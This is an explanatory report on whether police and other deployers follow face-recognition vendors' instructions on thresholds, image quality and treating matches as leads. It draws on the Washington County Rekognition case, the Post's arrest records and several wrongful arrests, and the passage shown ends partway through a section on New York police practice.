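# Whether deployers of algorithmic tools follow vendor instructions in practice

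## What vendor instructions ask for and what counts as a departure

Police forces, shops, universities, courts and hospitals use software that scores, ranks, matches or flags people. A detective searches a database of faces for a match to a suspect's photograph. A probation officer fills in a questionnaire and receives a score for the risk that someone will reoffend. The companies that make these algorithmic tools tell customers how to set them up, what data to enter and what they may do with the output. They rely on customers following these instructions to catch many of the software's errors. Evidence on whether customers do so is scattered across police records, regulators' files, court data, hospital studies, interviews and experiments.

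The vendor is the company or body that makes or supplies a tool. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a police force or a hospital, and the deployer's staff are the users. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which calls the vendor a "provider", instructions for use tell a deployer about a system's "intended purpose and proper use". A tool's intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which the vendor says it was made. Under the Act, sales material and technical documentation help define this use, as does the manual, so a claim in a brochure counts. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour.

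### Where the instructions are

A vendor may give instructions for one tool in several places. In August 2026, North Port, Florida, announced that its police department would renew a subscription to Clearview AI, a search engine that compares a photograph with more than 50 billion facial images from the public internet. North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) includes the contract papers. Whoever signs the order form acknowledges terms of service, a code of conduct for users and a privacy policy. The platform shows the same documents when a user logs in, and Clearview requires every user to complete training before getting access.

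Risk questionnaires for courts and prisons come with a printed manual, and medical devices come with a label. *Rekognition face matching*, a "service card" from Amazon Web Services, is much like a label. It lists the intended uses, limits and test results of Amazon's face comparison software.

### Five kinds of instruction

Some instructions concern settings. In face recognition, the setting is usually the threshold, the score below which a tool shows no result or raises no alert. AWS gives 95 out of 100 as an example for checking identities and 80 for sorting photographs, and recommends 99 for police work. The biometrics company Innovatrics instead tells developers, in *Identification (1:N)*, to tune the threshold on representative data and to treat the values in its manual as illustrations. A customer who just copies one of those values has departed from the instructions.

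Vendors also set conditions on input quality. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the smallest face in an image of 1600 by 900 pixels should measure at least 45 pixels. A poor image can produce a false match, which is worse than no match. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a photograph of somebody else.

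A third group of instructions covers how customers may use the output. Clearview supplies its results "solely as an investigative lead", meaning information that may start an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. The customer must verify a result through further research before relying on it for any legal purpose.

Scope of use covers who may use a tool and for what. AWS tells police not to use its feature for recognising celebrities in films, which is designed to tolerate more false matches. Clearview restricts its product to official government work. A licensed user who runs a search for an unlicensed colleague also departs from Clearview's terms, unless the order form allows it.

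Upkeep means the training, local testing and monitoring that continue after purchase. The terms in the City of North Port papers require an administrator inside the police department to monitor its users' search histories. AWS advises customers to sample their input images at random and to retest the system periodically, because a change in the images or the service can change the results.

These kinds of instruction leave different evidence of whether they were followed. An investigator can read a threshold from a configuration file years later. Departures from an instruction to treat a match as a lead are hard to count, because an investigator can find them only if someone recorded what happened between the search and the arrest.

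### Departures, policy breaches and overrides

A departure is any use that does not match an instruction, whether through ignorance, choice or necessity. The term does not imply fault, since a hospital may have good reason to use a tool on patients the vendor did not have in mind.

Breaking the deployer's own policy is different from departing from the vendor's instructions. Clearview leaves each customer to write its own policies and train its staff in them. Suppose a police force requires a second officer to review every match. A detective who skips the review breaks the force's policy but may still have verified the match as Clearview asks. If the policy allowed arrests on a match alone, a detective could follow it and still depart from Clearview's terms. The two sets of rules are connected, though, because Clearview also makes the customer responsible for ensuring that users comply with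 the customer's own guidelines.

An override is a user's decision not to do what the tool recommends. Instructions often allow overrides, so an override is not necessarily a departure from them. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a risk questionnaire for offenders widely used in the United States and Canada, lets the assessor replace the calculated risk level with another. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, by the tool's publisher, MHS, explains that under the manual, assessors should override in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, on reasonable evidence, and should record why.

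The published rates fall on both sides of that limit. MHS cites Frechette and Lussier, who found 650 overrides among 15,744 people assessed in Quebec, or 4.1 per cent. It also cites Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, who found overrides for 35 per cent of sex offenders and 15 per cent of other offenders. Those last two rates exceed the manual's limit, but each override may have had a sound, recorded reason, because the limit applies to an organisation's overall rate rather than to individual overrides.

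A deployer can breach the same instruction by relying on a tool too much or by ignoring it. Northpointe, the developer of the COMPAS risk assessment for adult offenders, supports professional judgment "in concert with" the statistical score. An officer who copies the score into a recommendation without considering the person departs from that instruction, and so does an officer who leaves the score unread in the file. A study that counts only disagreements with the tool will miss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and may record a justified override as a failure to comply.

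### Written and built-in safeguards

A written safeguard exists only in documentation and works only if someone follows it. Clearview's rule about leads is an example, because the search engine returns the same faces whether or not the detective intends to verify them. A built-in safeguard is one that the software itself applies, such as a fixed threshold or a blocked function. A block is a hard stop if the user cannot dismiss it or can pass it only by a special procedure.

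Many products fall somewhere in between. Grother illustrates a Clearview search in which the software first applies a threshold of 45 and returns nothing. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two leads, scored 43.1 and 42.8. The software enforces the threshold, but the user can change it. AWS leaves more to the customer, because Rekognition only returns a score and the customer's own procedure determines what counts as a match.

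A vendor can also enforce a written rule after a suspected breach. Clearview's terms require a customer to cooperate with an audit if the company suspects misuse, and allow the company to suspend the account. They also allow it to take no action on a complaint.

### Scores, thresholds and candidate lists

Face recognition software locates the face in a photograph, aligns and crops it, and converts it into a list of numbers called a template or face vector. It then compares this template with one from another photograph and produces a similarity score, which estimates how alike the two faces are. In a search, most systems repeat the comparison for every face in a stored collection, called the gallery, and sort the results by score. They return a ranked set of possible matches called the candidate list.

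A deployer can limit the candidate list by score or by length. In an example of Grother's, a search produces eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the user sees only the top candidate. If the list has a fixed length of eight and no threshold, the user sees all of them, and would see eight faces even if the person in the photograph were not in the gallery. In United Kingdom searches after an incident, the software also ranks the most similar images and an operator verifies them, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Without a threshold, the reviewer alone must reject the wrong people, and the instruction to verify is the main safeguard against police interviewing a lookalike. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes an automatic aid, a classifier that predicts whether the top-ranked candidate is the right person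 or the person searched for is missing from the gallery.

The scores have no common scale. Rekognition's runs from 0 to 100, while POST describes thresholds between 0 and 1, with some live police systems disregarding anything under 0.6. Grother compares results for photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's algorithm gave 6803.72 and another's gave 0.4118, both strong matches, while a 2014 algorithm from a third company gave 0.562, a failed match.

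A similarity score of 99 out of 100 does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the candidate is the right person. That chance depends on facts that a score for one pair of faces leaves out, including the number of other faces in the search, whether the right person is in the gallery, and what else the police know about the candidate. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* invites confusion by describing the score as a measure of "how likely" two faces are to belong to one person, though it adds that even 99 per cent similarity does not guarantee a match.

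False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that a comparison between two different people scores at or above the threshold. If the software compares a photograph with *N* faces of other people, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses the same formula. The numbers below are illustrative, although the last gallery is about the size of the UK's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records.

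| Faces in gallery (*N*) | False match rate (*f*) | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 3 | about 95% |
| 300,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.03 | about 3% |
| 16,500,000 | 0.0000001 | 1.65 | about 81% |

In the first row, the software correctly rejects 99.999 per cent of wrong pairs, but a search still returns three strangers on average. If the right person is also in the gallery and scores above the threshold, the user sees about four candidates, one of whom is correct. If the right person is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, even those with high scores.

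The same formula can be applied to vendors' test results. AWS reports that a laboratory tested Rekognition on high-quality images at a threshold of 95, and that in the worst of six demographic groups the software correctly rejected 99.99988 per cent of pairs of images showing different people, a false match rate of 0.0000012. If the formula holds for Rekognition, a search of 300,000 faces would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false match. Some vendors adjust the score itself for gallery size. According to Aware's *Comparison Scores*, a score of 4.0 for a single pair corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and in a search the software lowers the score by the logarithm of the gallery size.

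NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not follow the formula, and that some hold the rate of false matches steady as the gallery grows. *f* also varies between demographic groups. For one algorithm at one threshold, Grother shows false match rates among men aged 20 to 35 from about 1 in 24,000 for Eastern Europeans to about 1 in 1,550 for West Africans.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but Innovatrics' *Accuracy* explains that it also makes the software miss more true matches. A team looking for a missing child may sensibly accept many wrong faces, which would be unacceptable in a system that opens doors unattended. No single threshold suits every use, so vendors tell customers to choose one for the task and test it.

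### Questions for each case

The first question about any reported departure is who wrote the instruction. If the police force wrote it rather than the vendor, the case is evidence about whether staff follow the force's own rules, but only weak evidence about whether they follow the vendor's instructions.

A vendor's instructions may not reach the user, because the commander who signs a contract is seldom the detective who runs the search. An older version of Clearview AI's *User Agreement* placed the code of conduct under the app's Settings menu, where users had to look for it.

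Vendor instructions can be unclear. Clearview's verification clause calls for "additional research and investigation" but doesn't specify how much. AWS has recommended a threshold for police on one page, while its service card mentions a moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Someone who read only one of these pages would misunderstand what AWS permits.

Departures differ in what the user did instead. Replacing the prescribed check with another one is different from doing no check at all. Whether harm followed is a separate question. An arrest based on a match alone is a departure even if the suspect is guilty, and an officer who carefully verifies a match can still be fooled by a lookalike.

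Finally, departures tend to come to light when something has gone wrong, so a collection of known cases can't show how common they are. Police in England and Wales used retrospective face search 252,798 times in 2024, according to POST. Even a long list of wrongful arrests would not show how officers handled the rest of those searches.

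## Amazon's 99 per cent threshold and the Washington County sheriff

In July 2018 Amazon told police to disregard any match from Rekognition, its face comparison software, that scored below 99 out of 100. Six months later the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, said it used no threshold. It is hard to call this a simple refusal to follow instructions, because Amazon had published very different settings for the same office in 2017 and later defended what the office did.

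### The 2017 blog post

Chris Adzima, a systems analyst at the sheriff's office, built its search tool soon after Amazon launched Rekognition. In June 2017, Amazon published his account, *Using Amazon Rekognition to Identify Persons of Interest for Law Enforcement*, as a guest post on its blog. Adzima (2017) explained how the office had uploaded 300,000 booking photographs going back to 2001, and included the code for two ways of searching them.

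The code for the office's internal website asked for up to five faces and set no threshold, so Rekognition applied its default of 80. The code for the phone app set a threshold of 0.85. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later cited this as 85 per cent, which is presumably what Adzima meant. But thresholds run from 0 to 100, according to AWS's reference page for *SearchFacesByImage*, the function the app called. If the scale was the same in 2017, a setting of 0.85 filtered out almost nothing, and any police force that copied Amazon's example got the same result.

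Adzima tested the website on 20 photographs from a detective who knew who the people were. Staff ran each one, picked the face they thought matched best, and were right 75 per cent of the time. That figure measures the combined accuracy of the software and the staff, and he does not report comparing different thresholds.

He also described a theft from a hardware store. A self-checkout camera had caught the thief's face, and the search returned four people with more than 80 per cent similarity. One looked familiar to the staff, and the detective found him on Facebook wearing the same hoodie as the thief. The office later defended its whole approach in similar terms, arguing that the software could return weak matches because a person checks them.

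### The ACLU's test and Amazon's replies

On 26 July 2018 the ACLU's Northern California branch published a test of Rekognition at its default setting. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) reported that the group had built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it with a picture of every member of the House and Senate. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to someone else's arrest photograph. People of colour made up about 20 per cent of Congress but nearly 40 per cent of the false matches. BuzzFeed News reported that Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had independently verified the results.

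The ACLU's test produced false matches in about 5 per cent of searches, but its gallery was small. By the formula for gallery size given earlier, 28 false matches in 535 searches of 25,000 faces imply a false match rate of roughly 1 in 465,000. In a gallery of 300,000 photographs, like Washington County's, the same rate would produce at least one false match in nearly half of all searches. This projection is rough because it assumes that Rekognition follows the formula, and because a still from a shop camera is a much worse image than a politician's portrait.

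Amazon replied the same day that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that an 80 per cent threshold was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that the company advised police to use at least 95 per cent. Snow answered that Amazon made no effort to ask customers what they used the tool for and gave them all the same default. He added that Amazon's website at the time recommended 80 per cent for recognising human faces.

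Amazon raised its recommended confidence threshold again on 27 July. Matt Wood, who ran deep learning and AI at AWS, the Amazon division that sells Rekognition, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that Amazon would "continue to recommend" that police use a threshold of at least 99 per cent, and then treat a match as one input among others. The word "continue" is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent a spokesperson had given the day before. The ACLU (2018) responded with a timeline in which Amazon moved from 80 to 95 to 99 per cent within 48 hours, with no earlier mention of 99.

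Wood also reran the ACLU's test at the higher setting. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes his result that the misidentification rate "dropped to zero" on a collection of faces 30 times larger than the ACLU's. In January 2019, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* reported a second test by Amazon. The test compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a public set of a million images and again found no false matches at 99 per cent.

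These results support Amazon's claim that the low threshold caused the ACLU's 28 errors, but they don't establish that 99 per cent is the right setting for detectives. Both figures cover only false matches. A police force also needs to know how many correct matches it would lose at 99 per cent, especially with the poor images detectives often have.

### What the sheriff's office was doing

Amazon wrote the January 2019 post to answer researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who had found that Rekognition's facial analysis performed poorly at classifying women of colour. The company repeated that police should use the 99 per cent threshold "as documented". It also said it suspended customers who used its services irresponsibly, and that in more than two years it had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition.

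The following week Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office whether it followed the 99 per cent threshold. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," its public information officer replied. A source inside the office said the score played no part in any decision. The information officer later added that the office had only ever treated search results as leads, not matches, and that its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone.

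The Washington Post, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owned, sent journalists to the sheriff's office for two days in March 2019. The Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police* carries their report. Deputies received five possible matches for every search, however low the scores, and the screen didn't show the scores. Adzima told the reporters he had designed it this way because deputies wondered whether they had made a mistake when a search returned nothing.

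To return five faces for every search, the sheriff's office probably had to choose a threshold itself. Rekognition applies a default of 80 unless the customer enters another value, and that default would have produced short or empty lists for some searches. The office must have set the threshold at or near zero, and the 0.85 in the published phone code would have been low enough.

Deputies ran more than 1,000 searches in 2018. At five results each, the searches returned more than 5,000 possible matches, though some people probably appeared more than once because the gallery held a photograph for each booking.

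The sheriff's office trained its users by emailing them its four-page policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed that a search for O.J. Simpson had returned a white man with a beard, to warn them that a person must still interpret the results. Amazon had supplied documentation and technical support but gave the investigators no direct training, according to Gizmodo.

Deputies could also search with an artist's sketch, which AI experts told the Post made a false match more likely. Amazon said sketches did not violate its rules, provided human reviewers would "pay close attention to the confidence of any matches". Washington County's deputies couldn't do this, because Adzima had removed the scores from their screens. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reported that Amazon told Business Insider the sketch search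 was an experiment and not part of the system in use. That conflicts with the Post's report that the office allowed such searches and had tried one in a test case.

### Whether the office broke an instruction

Whether the office departed from Amazon's 99 per cent rule depends partly on the date, because Amazon had not yet announced the rule in 2017. The company was then promoting the office's work as an example, and an Amazon account executive emailed Adzima that year to say "You're AWS-famous now". Two accounts differ on who designed the office's system, though in both, Amazon knew the office well. *About-Face*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, says that Amazon worked with the office to develop a system that returned five candidates regardless of score. The Post credits the design to Adzima and describes Amazon's account executives as surprised and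 excited by police use of the technology.

After July 2018 the office was departing from a public recommendation, but Amazon's documentation allowed police a lower threshold in "scenarios that benefit from a larger set of potential matches", and gave missing persons as an example. This exception could cover nearly everything the office did, since a detective with a blurred picture of a shoplifter also benefits from a larger set. If it is limited to situations like the missing persons example, it doesn't cover the searches Gizmodo's source described, which were in cases from theft to homicide.

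Amazon's own staff then weakened the rule further. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that not using the 99 per cent threshold was not an irresponsible use of Rekognition, so the company's threat to suspend irresponsible customers didn't apply. On Twitter, according to POGO, Wood defended the sheriff's office by saying that people reviewed every lead, and another spokesman spoke favourably of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads".

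Amazon soon returned to the stricter position. Its next guidelines, in February 2019, called for a 99 per cent threshold whenever police used face recognition to identify someone or in a way that could threaten civil liberties, and described human review as "a necessary component" of police use. The Post's journalists visited a month later and found deputies still searching without a threshold. This clearly departed from the guidelines, although Amazon had already shown that it would tolerate the practice.

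The office had a serious argument for its choice. One of its presentations, which the ACLU obtained through a public records request, shows a search that found the right person with a score of 96.03, a result that a threshold of 99 would have hidden. That threshold might also have hidden the four hits in the hardware store case, since Adzima says only that they scored above 80. If trained people check every lead, they lose some time on wrong faces but may fail to solve a case if the right face is hidden.

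Amazon had asked for both the threshold and the human check, and the office kept only the check. It also made the check harder by showing deputies five faces without scores. A deputy who knew that the best of the five had scored 40 would have a reason to drop them all. Marc Brown, a public defender in Oregon, worried that once the computer has pointed to someone, investigators start to look for evidence against that person and stop asking who committed the crime. The office could have shown deputies the low-scoring faces with their scores, which would have kept the 96.03 match and still warned them about the weak ones.

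Nobody outside the office can tell how well the human check worked, because deputies didn't have to mention a face search in their arrest reports. Officials credited the software with dozens of arrests, but when the Post requested the records, it received only nine case reports that mentioned face recognition. Deputies and public defenders said nobody had yet challenged an arrest as the result of a mistaken match, but a defence lawyer is unlikely to challenge a search that the arrest report leaves out. The office may have followed its own policy in every case, and it may equally have followed Amazon's instruction to treat matches as leads while ignoring the one about the threshold.

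Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 per cent to police but shipped Rekognition to everyone with a default of 80, so a police force that kept the default was not following Amazon's advice. Wood compared the threshold to an oven temperature, which a cook may set wrongly, and suggested that the government should specify the threshold for police. In the meantime, Amazon could have done so itself, for example by giving police accounts a different default.

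### The moratorium and the rules in 2026

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software for a year. Fortune (2020) reported that Amazon said it hoped to give Congress time to pass rules. IBM had announced days earlier that it would stop selling face recognition altogether. In May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

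An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the moratorium covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, which is narrower than the headlines suggested. When the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon replied that the software has many functions unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. Charles Forrest, a former employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke the moratorium by selling face recognition to UK police. Amazon denies this, as Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported in 2024.

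AWS's service terms, last updated on 11 May 2026, still included the moratorium, with an exception for finding missing persons. It applies to use by "police departments" in criminal investigations, which on its face covers most of what Washington County did with the tool. The terms also require any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations to train its staff and publish a description of how it uses the system. An appropriately trained person must independently examine the evidence before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. Except in an emergency, the agency may not keep a specific person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order.

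AWS wrote these duties in early 2020, just before the moratorium, after consulting police customers and civil society groups. They would have changed a good deal in Washington County, where training consisted of an email, but not the threshold, because the terms don't specify one. AWS still advises 99 per cent on a question-and-answer page, but the default remains 80.

The moratorium is largely a written safeguard. A search request to Rekognition has five fields, covering the gallery, the image, the threshold, the number of faces and the image quality. None of them records the purpose of the search, so the software can't distinguish a detective looking for a thief from one looking for a missing child. Amazon can close a police force's account for a breach, but only if it learns of the breach.

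### What one case can show

The Washington County case shows that a vendor can publish an instruction, repeat it in the press and use it to rebut critics while its best-known police customer does not follow it. A customer can do this without being careless. The sheriff's office had a written policy and a reason for its choice, and it told reporters what it was doing. Anyone judging Rekognition's safety in 2019 from Amazon's tests at 99 per cent was relying on results for a threshold that the county's deputies did not use.

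The case can't show how common this was. Gizmodo knew of no other police force using Rekognition at the time, though police in Orlando, Florida, had tested it, and Amazon refused to name any other police customers. The sheriff's office may also have been unusual, since it published its code and let journalists ride in its patrol cars. Amazon was best placed to find out what its customers did, because each search reached its servers with the threshold either set or left at the default. The company declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracked those settings.

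## Police records and inspections on how facial recognition matches are used

The sheriff's office in Washington County ignored Amazon's threshold, but its policy was to treat every search result as a lead. Many police forces that buy from other companies have a similar rule that a match may start an inquiry, but officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. Journalists, defence lawyers and official inspectors have found officers breaking this rule in both the United States and Britain, though nobody has measured how often it happens.

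### Who wrote the rule

Clearview AI includes the rule in its contracts, but in most of the cases below the police wrote it themselves. Under the St. Louis policy, officers must not use search results, which are described as "nonscientific", as the sole basis for any decision. London's Metropolitan Police describes retrospective search (searching stored photographs after an incident) as a way to "develop intelligence leads" that investigators then corroborate. The Michigan State Police runs searches for local detectives and prints the rule on the results.

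Facial recognition searches of the UK's Police National Database use software made by Cognitec and are subject to a national rule. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* states that search results are intelligence, not evidence, and that a person must review them by eye.

Police rules and vendors' instructions often both require evidence beyond a facial recognition match before an arrest, so a detective who arrests someone on a Clearview match alone may well break both. Officers have more reason to follow the police rules, because their own force trains them in those rules and can discipline them for ignoring them. Officers who neglect the police rules are unlikely to be more careful about vendor instructions in a contract that someone else signed.

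### The Washington Post's arrest records

Few American police departments keep records of their face searches, and most have no duty to report them. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches.

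Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 (in 12 states) had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this contradicted the department's own policy.

| Departments | Number | The 15 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as using face recognition | 75 | 20% |
| Shared arrest records | 40 | 38% |
| Gave enough detail to judge | 23 | 65% |

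The Post reported the last of these shares as "nearly two-thirds". That is the right figure for the departments whose records the journalists could judge, but those departments may not be typical. If all 17 departments with vague records had made such arrests, the share among the 40 would be 80 per cent. The 35 that shared nothing could raise or lower the overall share, because a department may withhold records to hide bad practice or may have none to send.

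The figures also count departments, not arrests. One uncorroborated arrest was enough to put a department among the 15, however many arrests it had made with the software. Florence, Kentucky, had four uncorroborated arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published.

Another weakness of arrest records as evidence is that they leave out much of the work of officers who followed this rule. A detective who gets a match, confirms the person's alibi and drops the lead has followed the rule, but the case never enters the sample because there is no arrest. The Post's records can still prove that officers in many places broke the rule.

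The wording of some police reports suggests that officers misunderstood the software's results. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In another, they wrote that they had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. As explained earlier, even a very high similarity score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

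### Whether a second look counts as other evidence

Most of the departments declined to answer the Post's questions. Some denied arresting anyone on a match alone but offered no supporting documents. Others argued that an officer can look at two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor in Florence, defended his local police by saying, "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods."

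The argument has some force, because the police rules, like Clearview's terms, are vague about what counts as other evidence. A detective who studies the two faces carefully, or shows the suspect's photograph to a witness, has done more than accept the match. According to *Arrested by AI*, the journalists' summary for the Online Journalism Awards, police often confirmed a match in only one of these two ways. The Post appears not to have counted either as independent evidence. Counting a witness's choice would probably leave fewer than 15 departments at fault.

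The Post's stricter view is better. The software chose the candidate because the face resembles the one in the picture, so an officer who looks again and sees a resemblance learns very little. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that the same problem affects photo lineups, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from several photographs. The software may have found someone who looks so much like the culprit that many witnesses could not tell them apart.

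A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker a lineup identification is as evidence when any innocent suspect would be a lookalike found by software. Suppose the suspect has a 20 per cent chance of being guilty before the lineup, or odds of 1 to 4. A witness picks a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the odds are multiplied by 60/10, or 6, and the chance of guilt rises to 60 per cent. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, the same signed statement from the witness multiplies the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2, and the chance of guilt rises from 20 to about 23 per cent.

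Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face doesn't have this weakness. In several of the wrongful arrests the Post examined, police had such evidence or could easily have obtained it. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a 2019 robbery after a face search, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another potential suspect. Woodbridge later paid $300,000 to settle Parks's lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing.

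Police in Miami wrongly arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after facial recognition software correctly identified him in a video from a bank. A bank investigator had mistakenly given them video of Vernau, a customer who was cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque on the day somebody else cashed the fraudulent one. According to Vernau's lawyer, the police never checked his bank accounts or the time stamp on the transaction, either of which would have revealed the mistake. Vernau spent three days in jail. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped him, because a face search can identify the person in a picture but cannot determine what that person did.

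### The warning on Robert Williams's match report

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Detroit police sent a still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, where an image examiner, Jennifer Coulson, ran it through the state's face recognition system. The software returned hundreds of photographs as possible matches, and Coulson picked Robert Williams, who was not the thief. In testimony quoted by the Post, she explained that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips".

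The state police then sent Detroit a report on the match. According to Kashmir Hill, who first reported the case in The New York Times in June 2020, a warning in bold capitals at the top stated that the document was not a positive identification. The warning also stated that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

Detroit investigators put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had not seen the theft, only the shop's video of it, so she was comparing his photograph with the same footage the software had used. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

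The state police wrote this warning, not the software vendor, but the case is still a good test of whether printed warnings work. A detective may never see a vendor's manual, but this warning was clear and appeared on the document the investigators were working from. They still went ahead with no evidence against Williams beyond his resemblance to the man in the video. One case can't show how often such warnings fail, since other detectives may have read the same warning and dropped a weak lead.

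The division of labour between the state and investigators may have made things worse, because each could assume that the other had done the careful checking. A state police spokeswoman told the Post that the state relies on investigators to corroborate every lead it sends them. The investigators received a name chosen by a trained examiner, which must have looked more reliable than raw computer output.

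Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence against a person identified by face recognition before they seek an arrest warrant. The settlement also bars detectives from going straight from a match to a photo lineup, as the investigators had done. The new rule still depends on officers to follow it, but it is much more specific than the old warning.

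### A blurred photograph in St. Louis

Police near St. Louis erred earlier in the process, in the photograph they used for the search. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform and left him with a brain injury. Months later Matthew Shute, a transit police detective, used a still from a blurry video to search a regional collection of more than 250,000 mug shots. A hood and a surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. The software returned several names, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene.

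According to the system's user manual, the software can suggest likely candidates accurately only if the image is high-quality. Shute didn't follow this instruction, but the software still accepted the image. Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, described the software as "a search engine that is determined to give you a result". The Post doesn't identify who wrote the manual, so the instruction may have come from the vendor or from the regional police programme that runs the system.

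Shute could claim to have followed the letter of the local policy, which forbade officers to use a search result as the sole basis for a decision. By the time police arrested Gatlin, they also had a statement from the victim, Feldman. But Feldman had told them that he remembered very little, and body camera footage shows him setting Gatlin's photograph aside and pointing to another man. A second detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, and Feldman then chose Gatlin.

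A judge watched the footage in February 2024 and ruled that the court could not use the identification. At the hearing, Lima asked Shute whether he considered the steps he had taken a reliable way to identify a suspect, and Shute replied, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped all charges the next month. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

The St. Louis County police told the Post that they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest. If those measures were already in place in 2021, they did not prevent Gatlin from being jailed.

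### Lists of wrongful arrests

By January 2025, the Post knew of at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search. Seven were Black. In all eight cases, police made the arrest without independently connecting the person to the crime.

The eight wrongful arrests are strong evidence that the rule against arresting on a match alone matters, because basic police work would probably have cleared most of the suspects beforehand. They don't show how often officers break the rule. A case appears on the list only if the suspect was innocent, learned about the search and proved the mistake. Many suspects may never learn about the search. The police complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified", and when the Post published, only seven states had a law requiring police or prosecutors to disclose a face search. The list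 also leaves out guilty people whom police arrested on a match alone, although those arrests break the same rule.

The list is also certainly too short. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports that the Legal Aid Society, whose lawyers defend poor New Yorkers, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the last five years. The Post found only slightly more in the whole country. New York's high count is probably due more to how closely Legal Aid's lawyers look than to the city's police.

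One of the seven was Trevis Williams, who is not connected to the Detroit case. Police arrested him in April 2025 over an act of public lewdness in Manhattan and held him for two days. Williams told CBS New York that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall and that he is 6 feet 2. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

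### The New York watchdog

The New York Police Department (NYPD) wrote its own rules for facial recognition searches. According to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*, NYPD officials say the department does not use face recognition to establish probable cause and never treats a match as the sole cause for an arrest. Even if that is true of every arrest, the department could still have the problem seen in Detroit and St. Louis. If a detective takes a match to a witness and the witness agrees, the match is no longer the only evidence, even though the witness's choice depends on it.

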